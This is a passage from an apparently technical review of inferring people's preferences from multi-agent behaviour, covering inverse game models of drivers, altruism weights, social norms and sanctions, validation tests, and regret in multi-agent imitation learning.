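Precision rose from 4.4% to 51.0%, which Song presents as evidence for combining IRL with game theory. Most of the rise came with the basic model, in which the other driver isn't strategic. The next model added a strategic driver and nine features at the same time, so the remaining 4.3 percentage points can't be attributed to the strategic driver alone. Recall fell from 33.4% to 24.0%.

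The equations show that the strategic driver contributed nothing to these predictions. In a game, the value of cutting in should depend on whether the other driver yields. Song assumes that it has the same value U either way, so the expected value is

P(yield) · U + (1 − P(yield)) · U = U

and the other driver's response cancels out. The predicted chance of a cut-in is therefore the same as in a logit model of one person choosing alone. The higher precision must come from the extra features or from changes in how the model was tuned. A fair test of the game would keep the features the same and change only whether the value of cutting in depends on the other driver's response.

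The 4.4% precision reported for the older game is also doubtful. If 21.5% of the cases are cut-ins, finding 39% of them at that precision would require almost twice as many cut-in predictions as there were cases. The reported rates of correct predictions for cut-ins and for staying in lane imply a precision of about 29%. The learned models would still be more precise than that, but by much less than the elevenfold improvement Song reports. None of them matched the 78.5% accuracy of always predicting that the driver will stay in lane, partly because Song tuned them to detect cut-ins.

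The learned weights need similar caution. Song interprets them as drivers' priorities, such as a strong concern for safety when cutting in and a strong attachment to a comfortable lane. Three of the four weights that Song discusses equal 2.000, the highest value the search allowed, so they indicate the direction of a preference but not its strength. The training also gave extra importance to cut-ins, which makes the model overestimate how often they happen. This bias is useful in a warning system, but because of it the weights no longer describe the drivers who produced the data.

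### More than one sensible path

A driver at a crossing may reasonably pass either before or after another car, and the average of those two paths could lead straight into it. Most inverse dynamic game methods nevertheless model a recording as one best path plus noise. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) instead infer a probability distribution over whole paths for each person. A neural network learns which paths a person tends to take, given their recent movements and goal. A game model then lowers the probability of paths that conflict with those others are likely to take, and a second network learns how heavily to penalize each conflict.

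In simulations where a robot and four other agents had to cross at the same point, the robot acted about as well with the inferred model as with the true one. Training needed fewer than 100 demonstrations.

With this method, the observer could still mistake a constraint for a preference. The first network is supposed to represent what people would do alone, but it is trained on recordings of people interacting. If drivers at a busy junction always slow down for cross traffic, the network may learn that they intend to slow down even when there is none. The observer could reduce this risk by training the network on recordings of people moving alone.

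Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, replace the open-loop assumption in Peters and colleagues' method with a feedback game. A neural network estimates each driver's weights from recent movements and a map, so the weights can vary with the situation. Simulated drivers also stay closer to demonstrated behaviour when another car or an obstacle is near.

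In a simulated merge with five vehicles, Liu and colleagues recorded no collisions with their method and three with Peters and colleagues' method. When two agents swapped places, neither method produced a collision and their path errors were similar (0.13 and 0.12). Feedback alone probably doesn't explain the improvement in the merge, because an older feedback method still had two collisions. The experiments used simulated vehicles and small robots, so they don't show whether weights that change with the situation describe human drivers any better. A model with such weights can also treat a driver's response to other cars as a change in the weights, whereas a model with fixed preferences would have to explain it through the strategic interaction.

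## Separating self-interest from concern for others and from social norms

Suppose an observer has correctly inferred that a driver values letting another car in at 1. That value may combine personal gain, concern for the other driver, adherence to a local custom, and fear of an angry honk. The observer needs to separate these motives because each would lead the driver to act differently when circumstances change.

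### Four reasons to let a car in

A driver in slow traffic leaves a gap for a car waiting in a side street. The driver may dislike having a car edge in alongside, so leaving the gap benefits them. They may be altruistic and leave it because the other person has been waiting a long time. There may be a local convention that joining cars pull out without checking, so closing the gap would risk a collision. Or other drivers may honk at anyone who closes the gap.

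| Reason | If the other driver had less to gain | If the custom changed | If nobody could honk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benefit | Still lets cars in | Still lets cars in | Still lets cars in |
| Altruism | Lets cars in less often | Still lets cars in | Still lets cars in |
| Convention | Still lets cars in | Stops once joining cars wait | Still lets cars in |
| Fear of a sanction | Still lets cars in | Stops if people no longer honk about it | Stops |

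The table assumes that each change affects nothing else. In practice, a driver with less to gain may push in less, which would also change the first driver's benefit.

### A weight on other people's rewards

To separate self-interest from altruism, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that person i in a group of n people pursues

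Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ_k≠i r_k(s, a_k)

Here rᵢ is the person's intrinsic reward, and the altruism weight λᵢ multiplies the average intrinsic reward of the others. A person with a weight of 0 is selfish. With a weight of 1, the person values the others' average reward as much as their own. With a weight of −1, the person values lowering the others' average as much as raising their own reward by the same amount. If everyone's weight is −1, the game is zero-sum. If everyone's weight is n − 1, they all pursue the same sum of intrinsic rewards, like a team.

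Each person's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and their own action. Altruism therefore affects behaviour only through the situations people create for each other, as when one driver leaves a gap that benefits another a moment later.

Suppose Ben works a late shift with one colleague and can stay on to help the colleague finish. Staying is worth v to Ben and b to the colleague, and Ben gives the colleague's gain a weight of λ. If his precision is 1, his log-odds of staying are v + λb. Ann gains 2 from his help, and he stays with her on 73% of evenings, so v + 2λ ≈ 1. Another colleague, Carl, gains only 0.5.

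| Ben's own value of staying, v | Altruism weight, λ | Stays with Ann | Stays with Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| −1 | 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | −1 | 73% | 92% |

Ben might like working late, he might stay for his colleague's sake, or he might like working late enough to stay even though he dislikes helping. We can't tell which explanation is right from Ann's shifts alone, but we can from Carl's.

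### When regrouping people is enough

In this example the observer knows how much each colleague gains. Normally the observer has to infer that too, from the behaviour of people who may be altruistic. Villin and Dimitrakakis analysed this harder problem for people who play a QRE with a known precision. They proved that an observer who sees only one group's behaviour can't distinguish between intrinsic rewards that differ by shaping terms, even if the observer knows everyone's altruism weight.

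Watching a person in two groups can remove this ambiguity if the partners behave differently enough. Let T_a contain the probabilities of moving between states when the person takes action a in one group, and T′_a the same probabilities in the other. The observer builds a matrix by stacking one row of blocks for each action:

[ I − γT_a , I − γT′_a ]

The condition is that this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. With ten states and three actions, the matrix has 30 rows and 20 columns, and its rank must be 19. Shaping could then mask a change to the person's reward in both groups only if that change were a constant. If the partners behave identically, the two halves of the matrix are the same, so its rank is at most 10 and regrouping provides no further information.

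If every person appears in two groups that meet this condition, the observer can determine all the altruism weights exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, which is no more ambiguity than if the weights were known in advance. One extra person can be enough, because n + 1 people can form three groups of n in which everyone appears at least twice. For example, three colleagues who work in pairs form such groups when they rotate shifts. Each person's partners must also want something that the person can affect, since otherwise altruism would not change the person's behaviour.

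The result assumes that people know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is reasonable for colleagues but less so for strangers in traffic. It also assumes that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone. Suppose Ben would rather go home, with v = −1, but gives Ann's reward a weight of 1 and that of Carl, a close friend, a weight of 4. He would then stay with each of them on 73% of evenings, and the observer would conclude that he likes working late and cares about neither. Shifts with a third colleague could reveal the mistake, because the observer would have to fit three rates with only two unknowns.

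Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that everyone chooses with the same precision, which puts different people's rewards on a common scale. If Ann and Carl actually had half Ben's precision, the observer would infer half the true value of b for each of them and twice the true altruism weight for Ben.

### Two ways to estimate altruism

Both of Villin and Dimitrakakis's estimation methods are Bayesian, so they update prior beliefs about rewards and altruism using recordings from all the groups. The direct reward posterior (DRP) takes a candidate set of rewards and altruism weights, computes each group's QRE, and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be under it, averaging over possible values of the precision. DRP is slow. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume the QRE is unique, so in a game with several, DRP might compute one that the group isn't playing.

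The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) first estimates the policies that people followed, without considering their rewards. It then favours rewards under which those policies are close to logit responses, giving each candidate a weight proportional to its prior probability times exp(−c · Δ). The number c sets how strictly the method expects people to behave this way, and the gap Δ is

Δ = max_i Σ_s KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ σᵢ(· | s))

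where πᵢ is person i's estimated policy and σᵢ is the logit response to what the others actually do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If Ben stays with Carl on 73% of evenings but a candidate predicts 38%, the divergence is about 0.25, while a candidate that predicts 73% has a divergence of zero. PORP never has to solve for an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a version of the Nash gap.

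The tests used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four simulated people could form four groups of three, and every method received 200 recordings in total. The table shows the error in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with the logit-response gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP with the Nash-type gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
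| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | Not tested | 3.313 |

Regrouping cut the best method's error by a factor of about fifteen. DRP did well even with one group, which is surprising given the proof that one group leaves rewards ambiguous. The simulated people played exactly the kind of equilibrium DRP assumes, and its priors may have favored good answers among those that fit the data. DRP was less robust in four-player games, where more data made it worse. In those games, five groups already removed much of the ambiguity, and adding more had the drawback of leaving fewer recordings for each group.

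### When a kind partner does harm

Villin and Dimitrakakis then simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef values delivering soup, one values cooking it, and one values both. All three were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that pursued the replaced chef's inferred reward plus a chosen weight times the other chef's inferred reward. They varied this weight from −8 to 8 and compared each AI partner with one that used the true rewards.

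| Method | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs of chefs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | Not applicable | 0.548 |

With all three pairs, PORP produced partners that ranged from hostile to very helpful, even though none of the chefs had shown any altruism. With MAMQL, raising the AI's intended altruism did not make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made things worse.

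For example, suppose a chef blocks the cooking pot to annoy a colleague. If the observer infers that the chef likes standing beside the pot, a partner that tries to please the chef based on that inference will leave the pot blocked. The chef actually wants soup, so this leaves the chef worse off, and making the partner more altruistic only makes it try harder to do the wrong thing.

These chefs were simulated, in environments small enough to solve without neural networks. The method has not yet been tested on people whose altruism depends on who they are with or how those people treated them last time.

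### Selfish and generous drivers

Researchers had tried to measure drivers' concern for others several years earlier, using social value orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* describes a common test in which people choose among options such as 480 points each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the other, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the other. A person with an altruism weight above 0.3 would choose the first option. A person with a weight below −0.3 would choose the third, giving up 60 points compared with the second option to leave the other person 200 worse off.

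Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied this idea to traffic. They wrote driver 1's total reward as

g₁ = cos(φ) · r₁ + sin(φ) · r₂

where the angle φ is the driver's SVO. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° gives both drivers equal weight, 90° is purely altruistic and −45° is competitive. For angles between −90° and 90°, the altruism weight in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model is tan(φ).

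Schwarting and colleagues learned drivers' basic rewards from American motorway recordings. They represented how each driver weighs their own reward against other drivers' rewards as an angle, predicted the driver's path at different angles, and chose the angle whose path best matched the recording. On 92 merges, compared with a model that treated other cars as moving obstacles, a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared position error by 5%, the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18%, and an angle updated during the merge reduced it by 25%.

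Most of the improvement therefore came from the SVO and not from the game alone. But a flexible SVO angle can also reflect many other reasons for slowing down. In one recorded merge, the driver behind looked selfish, became more prosocial a few seconds later while dropping back to open a gap, then looked selfish again once the other car had merged. The driver's concern for others is unlikely to have changed that quickly. The estimate may instead have tracked the decision to yield, which is useful for prediction but is weak evidence of the driver's character.

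Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than other drivers. But merging drivers are running out of road, and unless the basic rewards fully account for this, their urgency will look like competitiveness. A driver who keeps going because the law gives them priority can also look selfish.

Later work kept the idea and added other motives. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL to estimate a driver's SVO and predict the car's path. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) studies how the degree of cooperation changes the equilibrium of a two-player game. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds that drivers tend to do what nearby drivers do. Li and colleagues, who model drivers probing each other, treat communication as a motive separate from self-interest. They found that wanting to learn about the other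 driver mattered more than wanting to signal, and varied more between drivers.

### Inferring shared rules

If a whole town lets cars in, the drivers may be following a norm rather than all being unusually kind. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that look for norms by assuming that everyone may be following the same ones. Each agent's reward is its own desire minus a cost for breaking norms it believes in:

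R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Σ_ν P(ν) · Cᵢ(ν) · ν(h)

P(ν) is the agent's belief that norm ν exists, Cᵢ(ν) is how much the agent minds breaking it, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history of actions h breaks the norm and 0 if not.

The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a norm of letting cars in exists, and expects drivers to let cars in 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each driver who lets a car in triples the odds that the norm exists, so after five different drivers do so, the observer is 93% sure that it does. If one driver did it five times, that driver might just be altruistic.

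This calculation requires knowing what people would do without the norm. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, everyone wanted apples, which grew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as cleaning the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, the newcomer believed in an average of 83% of the norms the experienced agents followed, but only 32% of all the norms it believed in were real. Earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps.

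Some of the errors came from overlapping rules. A rule about cleaning the river when it is more than 30% dirty also applies when it is more than 40% dirty, so the same cleaning supports both rules. An observer who accepts one rule should need further evidence for the other, but the method updates its belief in each rule separately to save computation. In other cases, the newcomer inferred a prohibition from the absence of a situation. It concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty.

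The newcomer also missed a real norm because it was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to catch up with the cleaner first and often couldn't. The newcomer's belief that the norm existed averaged only 40%.

Agents that started with no norms and learned from each other often settled on rules that served no purpose. An observer who discovers a norm therefore can't conclude that anyone benefits from it.

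### What a honk reveals

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents follow norms because breaking them is unpleasant in itself, and nobody punishes violations. With people, the observer also has to consider sanctions, which are acts of approval or disapproval. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of honking, which can punish a driver or warn of danger. The observer has to judge which from the context.

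Norms can influence behaviour in two ways. Sanctions can change the payoffs so that cooperation becomes worthwhile. A norm can also lead people to expect a particular one of several existing equilibria. In one model, agents get a reward for punishing what the group disapproves of. If people are similar, a driver's honk may reveal more about the town's norms than about what the driver wants.

An observer can measure the effect of a sanction only if the probability of the sanction changes. Suppose a driver who closes the gap faces a 40% chance of a honk and lets cars in 73% of the time. The city then bans honking, and the driver lets cars in only 27% of the time. With a precision of 1, the log-odds have fallen from 1 to −1, so the threat had lowered the driver's utility from closing the gap by 2, and each honk lowers it by 5. Without the threat, the driver would rather not let cars in. An effective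 sanction can be hard to spot in recordings because nobody honks when every driver complies.

The ban might also affect drivers by making them think the custom no longer matters. Experiments can vary such influences separately. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants delivered pizza on a virtual street while the researchers varied the bad example set by bystanders, the pressure to conform and enforcement by an authority.

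### Own taste or copying

People may also copy others without any threat. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024) separated this imitation from people's own preferences in an online experiment with 174 students. The students chose between paintings in one task and between answers to knowledge questions in the other. In each task, they made 50 choices alone, then ten more after seeing what five other people had chosen independently.

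The researchers predicted each student's own preference in the last ten choices from related earlier ones. For example, they estimated a preference between paintings A and B from how the student had compared each with C and D. The students therefore never repeated a choice, so a wish to be consistent could not hide the influence of others. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing option j as proportional to

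exp(w · vⱼ) · sⱼ^f

where vⱼ is the student's own liking for the option, w is the weight on that liking, and sⱼ is the share of people the student expects to choose it. If f is 0, the student ignores others. If f is above 1, the student follows the majority disproportionately, and if it is negative, the student avoids popular options.

The average f was 1.22 for paintings and 2.61 for questions. If a student would choose option A 73% of the time based on taste alone but expects only 30% of others to choose it, the student would choose A 49% of the time with the average f for paintings and 23% with the average for questions. A model with both preferences and copying predicted choices better than a model with only one of them. For questions, students may copy others to find the right answer, so copying doesn't necessarily show a wish to fit in.

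In some sessions of one experiment, an evaluator looked at six students' choices and picked one student to gain or lose €10. When choosing between paintings, students conformed more if they might lose money, because a person who chooses what others choose is harder to single out. They conformed less if they might gain money. Their answers to questions showed no such effect. The prospect of a reward or penalty can therefore change how much people copy each other without changing which painting they like.

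Average choices alone barely revealed how much students were copying, so an observer also needs a measure of their independent preferences. Choices influenced by copying still give some evidence of taste. In simulations of repeated choices using the fitted model, groups tended to move towards the option that most of their members liked.

### When a norm becomes a preference

All these methods treat a person's own preferences as separate from social pressure. *Tastes, Castes, and Culture* (Fehr and Hoff, 2011) argues that society can change preferences themselves. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, by Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, reports that people can acquire a dislike of unequal outcomes by learning what others prefer. A driver who first let cars in to avoid being honked at may, after twenty years, feel bad about closing the gap even on an empty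 street. It would then be misleading to say that the driver "really" wants to keep going but is held back by a norm.

An observer can tell motives apart by what would change them, wherever they came from. If a driver who usually lets other cars in closes the gap when nobody can honk, fear of a sanction matters. If the driver lets cars in even when unobserved but stops after moving to a town without the custom, the motive depends on believing that the norm exists, as in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model. If the driver still lets cars in there, it makes sense to count this as the driver's own preference, even though other people taught it.

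This makes the boundary gradual and dependent on when the behaviour is measured. A driver might keep the habit for a month after moving but lose it within five years, so the observer should report how long after the change the behaviour was measured.

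## Checking inferred preferences and acting on them

An inferred preference can be accurate enough for one purpose and useless for another. To predict how drivers will behave at a junction next month, a traffic engineer only needs a model that reproduces their habits. To predict how the same drivers will behave if the council installs a traffic light, the engineer needs a model that also predicts how they respond to each other in situations that recordings of the junction may not contain. To decide whether the light would make the drivers better off, the engineer needs to know how much they value each outcome, including aspects of it that never affect what they do.

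The two colleagues who hold back their notes show why this last purpose is so demanding. Each gets 1 if neither shares and 3 if both do. Sharing always lowers a person's own payoff by 1, and receiving the colleague's notes raises it by 3. But in a single encounter neither person controls whether the other shares, so the 3 cancels out of every comparison between a person's own actions. Both people would behave the same way with every partner even if the notes were worthless.

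To find out how much each colleague values the notes, the observer has to offer a choice that also determines what the other colleague does. For example, the observer could ask whether each would sign an agreement binding both, or how much each would pay for the other's notes.

### Five tests

The table lists five tests in order. Each purpose also requires all the tests above it.

| Test | How failure shows itself | Needed to |
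|---|---|---|
| Predict interactions left out of the fitting | Errors are much larger than on the fitted interactions, or no smaller than those of a simple guess | Predict the same people in the same setting |
| Compute the Nash gap of the fitted behaviour | Someone could gain far more by deviating than ordinary mistakes would explain | Predict behaviour after a change |
| Compare with a model that differs only in the strategic link | The game predicts no better, or its advantage is just as large when nobody else is nearby | Predict behaviour after a change |
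| Predict behaviour with new partners or rules | Predictions stay close to the old behaviour while people change theirs | Predict behaviour after a change |
| Repeat the inference with other solution concepts | The recommended decision changes | Serve people's interests |

For the first test, the observer should leave out whole encounters rather than single moments, because successive moments in one encounter are nearly identical.

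With real people, the observer has to compute the Nash gap from the inferred payoffs, since the true ones are unknown. Payoffs of zero always give a gap of zero, so it helps to compare the result with the gap for random play. If people make mistakes, some gap is normal even when the model is exactly right. At the narrow junction, for example, under QRE with a precision of 1, each driver could gain 0.28 per encounter by always waiting.

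In games too large to solve, Fu and colleagues estimate the gap by training each player further against fixed opponents and measuring the improvement. If this training misses the best deviation, the estimate is too low. A small gap also doesn't show that the inferred rewards are right. In Keep-Away, a system that copied the players' actions without learning any rewards had a gap of 0.032 under the true rewards, about the same as the gap for the best method that learned rewards.

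A comparison with a rival model should use the same features, data and tuning for both models. The comparison at the Washington intersections nearly did this, and the game model's advantage over a model of independent drivers was mostly limited to vehicles that had a partner to interact with.

To test predictions for new partners, the observer can fit the model to a person's encounters with some partners and predict the rest. Fu and colleagues propose a formal criterion, player-agnostic rationality. An inferred reward R̂ᵢ meets it if, for every policy π₋ᵢ the others might follow,

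| max_πᵢ R̂ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max_πᵢ Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε

where Rᵢ is the true reward. The criterion compares only how much the person could earn, so an inferred reward that swapped the values of braking and swerving would still pass. The observer should therefore check the predicted actions as well.

The last test matters most when someone will act on the result. At the narrow junction, different solution concepts gave different values for going first. If everyone obeyed a traffic light, the average gain per driver in each encounter would be as follows.

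| Solution concept | Inferred value of going first | Gain from the light |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| QRE, precision 1 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Level-1, precision 1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

If the light also made drivers wait on an empty road, causing an average loss of 1 per encounter, the light would be worthwhile under two of the models but not under QRE. The council should then collect more data before deciding.

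### Matching returns and limiting regret

A system that copies people's behaviour may do well until somebody responds to it. Suppose two shops keep their prices high and each earns 10 a week. A shop that undercut the other would earn 15 that week but only 4 a week after that, because its rival would keep prices low from then on. If each week counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, keeping prices high is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and undercutting is worth 15 + 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 51. Neither shop undercuts, so the records contain only high prices.

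Suppose one shop lets a system trained on these records set its prices. The records contain no examples of retaliation, so the system keeps prices high whatever the rival does. As long as the rival also keeps prices high, both shops earn what they earned before. But the rival can now undercut every week without retaliation, which is worth 150.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe this problem with two measures in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. The value gap is the most any player loses when everyone follows the copied policies instead of the original ones, and here it is zero. Regret is the most any player could gain by deviating. It is zero under the original policies and 50 under the copied ones. When players act independently, regret equals the Nash gap.

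If J is a player's total reward, the gain from a deviation φ has three parts:

J(copy, φ) − J(copy) = [J(copy, φ) − J(original, φ)] + [J(original, φ) − J(original)] + [J(original) − J(copy)]

For the rival shop, this is

50 = (150 − 51) + (51 − 100) + (100 − 100)

The final zero is the difference in returns when nobody deviates, and enough data can eliminate that difference. The −49 is what the rival would have gained by undercutting the original shop. The 99 depends on how that shop would have retaliated, and records of uninterrupted high prices don't show that.

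Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can match the frequency of every state and joint action exactly and still leave one player able to gain H − 2 by deviating. In a game with H steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, that is nearly the largest gain possible. The players in their example share the same reward, so the deviation would benefit both. High regret therefore shows that the copied behaviour is unstable, but not necessarily that deviating would harm anyone.

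Inferring rewards first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben always meet at the nearer of two cafés. Meeting there is worth 1 to each, meeting at the better café would be worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. A reward of 1 for meeting at either café fits their behaviour too. Under that reward, both choosing a café by coin toss is an equilibrium. It isn't one under the true payoffs, because either person could gain 0.25 on average by always going to the better café while the other kept tossing.

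Regret matters when people can reject a recommendation. If drivers always follow a route planner's advice, the planner only needs to match the returns of an earlier version, but if a busy driver may reject a long route, it also has to limit regret. Regret is calculated as if nobody else reacts when one person deviates, so Bergerault and colleagues use a different loss for rangers facing poachers who adapt.

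### When copying is safe

Copying is safer if the records include what happens after a deviation. If every state makes up at least a share β of the record, Tang and colleagues show that copying adds regret of at most the order of

ε · u · H / β

where ε is the copying error and u is the most that one wrong step can cost. If the rarest state appears 1% of the time, dividing by β multiplies the bound by 100. Tang and colleagues remove this factor in two ways. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. BLADES asks the original players what they would do in the states that deviations lead to, so it doesn't need those states to appear in the record. Both algorithms check every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

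*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying recorded behavior can work without data on every state, if the data cover the states reached by best responses to the copied policies. In some games where profitable deviations lead to states outside the data, no method using only recordings can guarantee a small Nash gap, even with unlimited recordings and known dynamics.

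The data must cover more than the deviations that would make sense against the original players. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* with a three-state game. One player avoids a state where the opponent plays well, so the data contain no examples of how the opponent plays there. A copy of the opponent may play badly in that state, which makes it worth entering. Similarly, in the shop example, undercutting would be foolish against the original shop but is profitable against the copy.

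When the system can ask the original players for advice, one algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to bring the Nash gap below ε. An earlier method needed on the order of 1/ε⁸, so halving the gap could take 256 times as many answers, rather than four times as many. It is easy to ask a shopkeeper how they would respond to undercutting, but they may not do what they say.

A system may also be able to apply what it learned in one state to similar states it has never encountered. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, tested this in a race between two players on a 3-by-3 grid. Copying fitted the recorded behaviour perfectly, but a Nash gap remained with two of the three ways of describing the states. With the third, which used features learned by a neural network, the gap fell to zero.

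Viano and colleagues also trained a system to copy a perfect player of Connect4, a game in which the first player can force a win. The copy won none of its games when it moved first against an opponent designed to exploit it, and 54% when it moved first against the noisiest opponent. A system that also queried the perfect player while exploring new positions won 21% of its games against the exploiting opponent and 97% against the noisiest one.

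Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, find that copying is also safer when each player's policy is best whatever the others do. With n players, rewards between −1 and 1, and an average copying error of ε, the Nash gap is then at most

2nε / (1 − γ)²

For two players and a discount factor of 0.95, guaranteeing a gap below 1 requires an ε of 0.000625. With two actions, each player's choice probabilities must be accurate to within about 0.03 percentage points on average. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound. In other games, the bound also depends on how much a player's best response changes when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Bergerault and colleagues prove that there is probably no fast general way to compute the smallest gap compatible with a given copying error, even for someone who knows the whole game.

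In large populations, small copying errors can build up as people respond to the crowd. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) gives a regret bound that can grow exponentially with the number of steps when a system copies individual actions. With adversarial training, the bound grows only with the square of the number of steps.

### Copying an equilibrium or serving preferences

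Low regret doesn't make an outcome good. If an assistant copied the colleagues who hold back their notes, neither would have a reason to deviate, but each would get a payoff of only 1. An assistant that serves their preferences would try to arrange for each to get 3.

Both people have to change their behaviour to achieve this. If only Ann's assistant shares, she gets 0 and Ben gets 4. Even after both agree to share, each could gain 1 by breaking the agreement, so they need some way to enforce it. Switching to the better café is easier, because once both have switched, neither wants to go back.

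Other people may also rely on the existing equilibrium. In the town where the convention is that uphill drivers go first, they do so 98.2% of the time. If an automated car coming downhill also tried to go first, perhaps because its designers thought that rule was safer, both cars would have to brake hard in almost every encounter. The new rule might be better for everyone, but only if the whole town adopted it at the same time.

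A change that suits all the players can harm people outside the model. Two shops in a price war are in the same position as the colleagues, since both would prefer that they both charge more. A system that served the shops' preferences would help them raise prices at their customers' expense. The customers would be better off if the system imitated the shops' current behavior and kept prices low.

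Copying past behaviour can preserve outcomes that nobody wants. If everyone in an office withheld their notes but would prefer that everyone shared, assistants trained on what they did would keep withholding the notes, even though the assistants could easily arrange an exchange. Later systems trained on the assistants' records would learn the same habit. Copying is a sensible default when the designer is unsure what people want or can't coordinate a change, but there is less reason to copy once people can say they would prefer something else.

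An offer that takes effect only if everyone accepts avoids some of the risks of both approaches. Ann's assistant could offer to share her notes if Ben shares his. If he refuses, she is no worse off. Unlike his earlier choices, his answer also provides evidence of whether he values her notes. But such offers let one person block a change that would help everyone else, and they don't protect customers or other outsiders.

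Sharing notes benefits both colleagues, so the designer doesn't have to weigh one against the other. But most changes help some people more than others. Suppose one new rota is worth 3 more to Ann and 1 more to Ben than the present rota, and another is worth 1 more to Ann and 2 more to Ben. Adding up the gains favours the first rota by 4 to 3. However, Ben would behave the same way if his payoffs were three times as large and his precision a third as high, and the total would then favour the second rota by 7 to 6.

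Multiplying the gains instead of adding them favours the first rota on either scale, by 3 to 2 or by 9 to 6. But this rule measures gains from the present rota, so any unfairness in that rota is built into the baseline. The inferred payoffs don't show which rule is right, so the designer has to justify the choice on ethical grounds.

The designer also has to decide whether to count what people want for each other. If Ben's payoff includes concern for Ann, adding his payoff to hers counts her interests twice. If he resents her, his resentment counts against her. Using only intrinsic rewards avoids both problems, provided the observer has correctly separated those rewards from altruism and spite. In the simulated kitchen, mistakes in separating them could cause an assistive partner to do harm.
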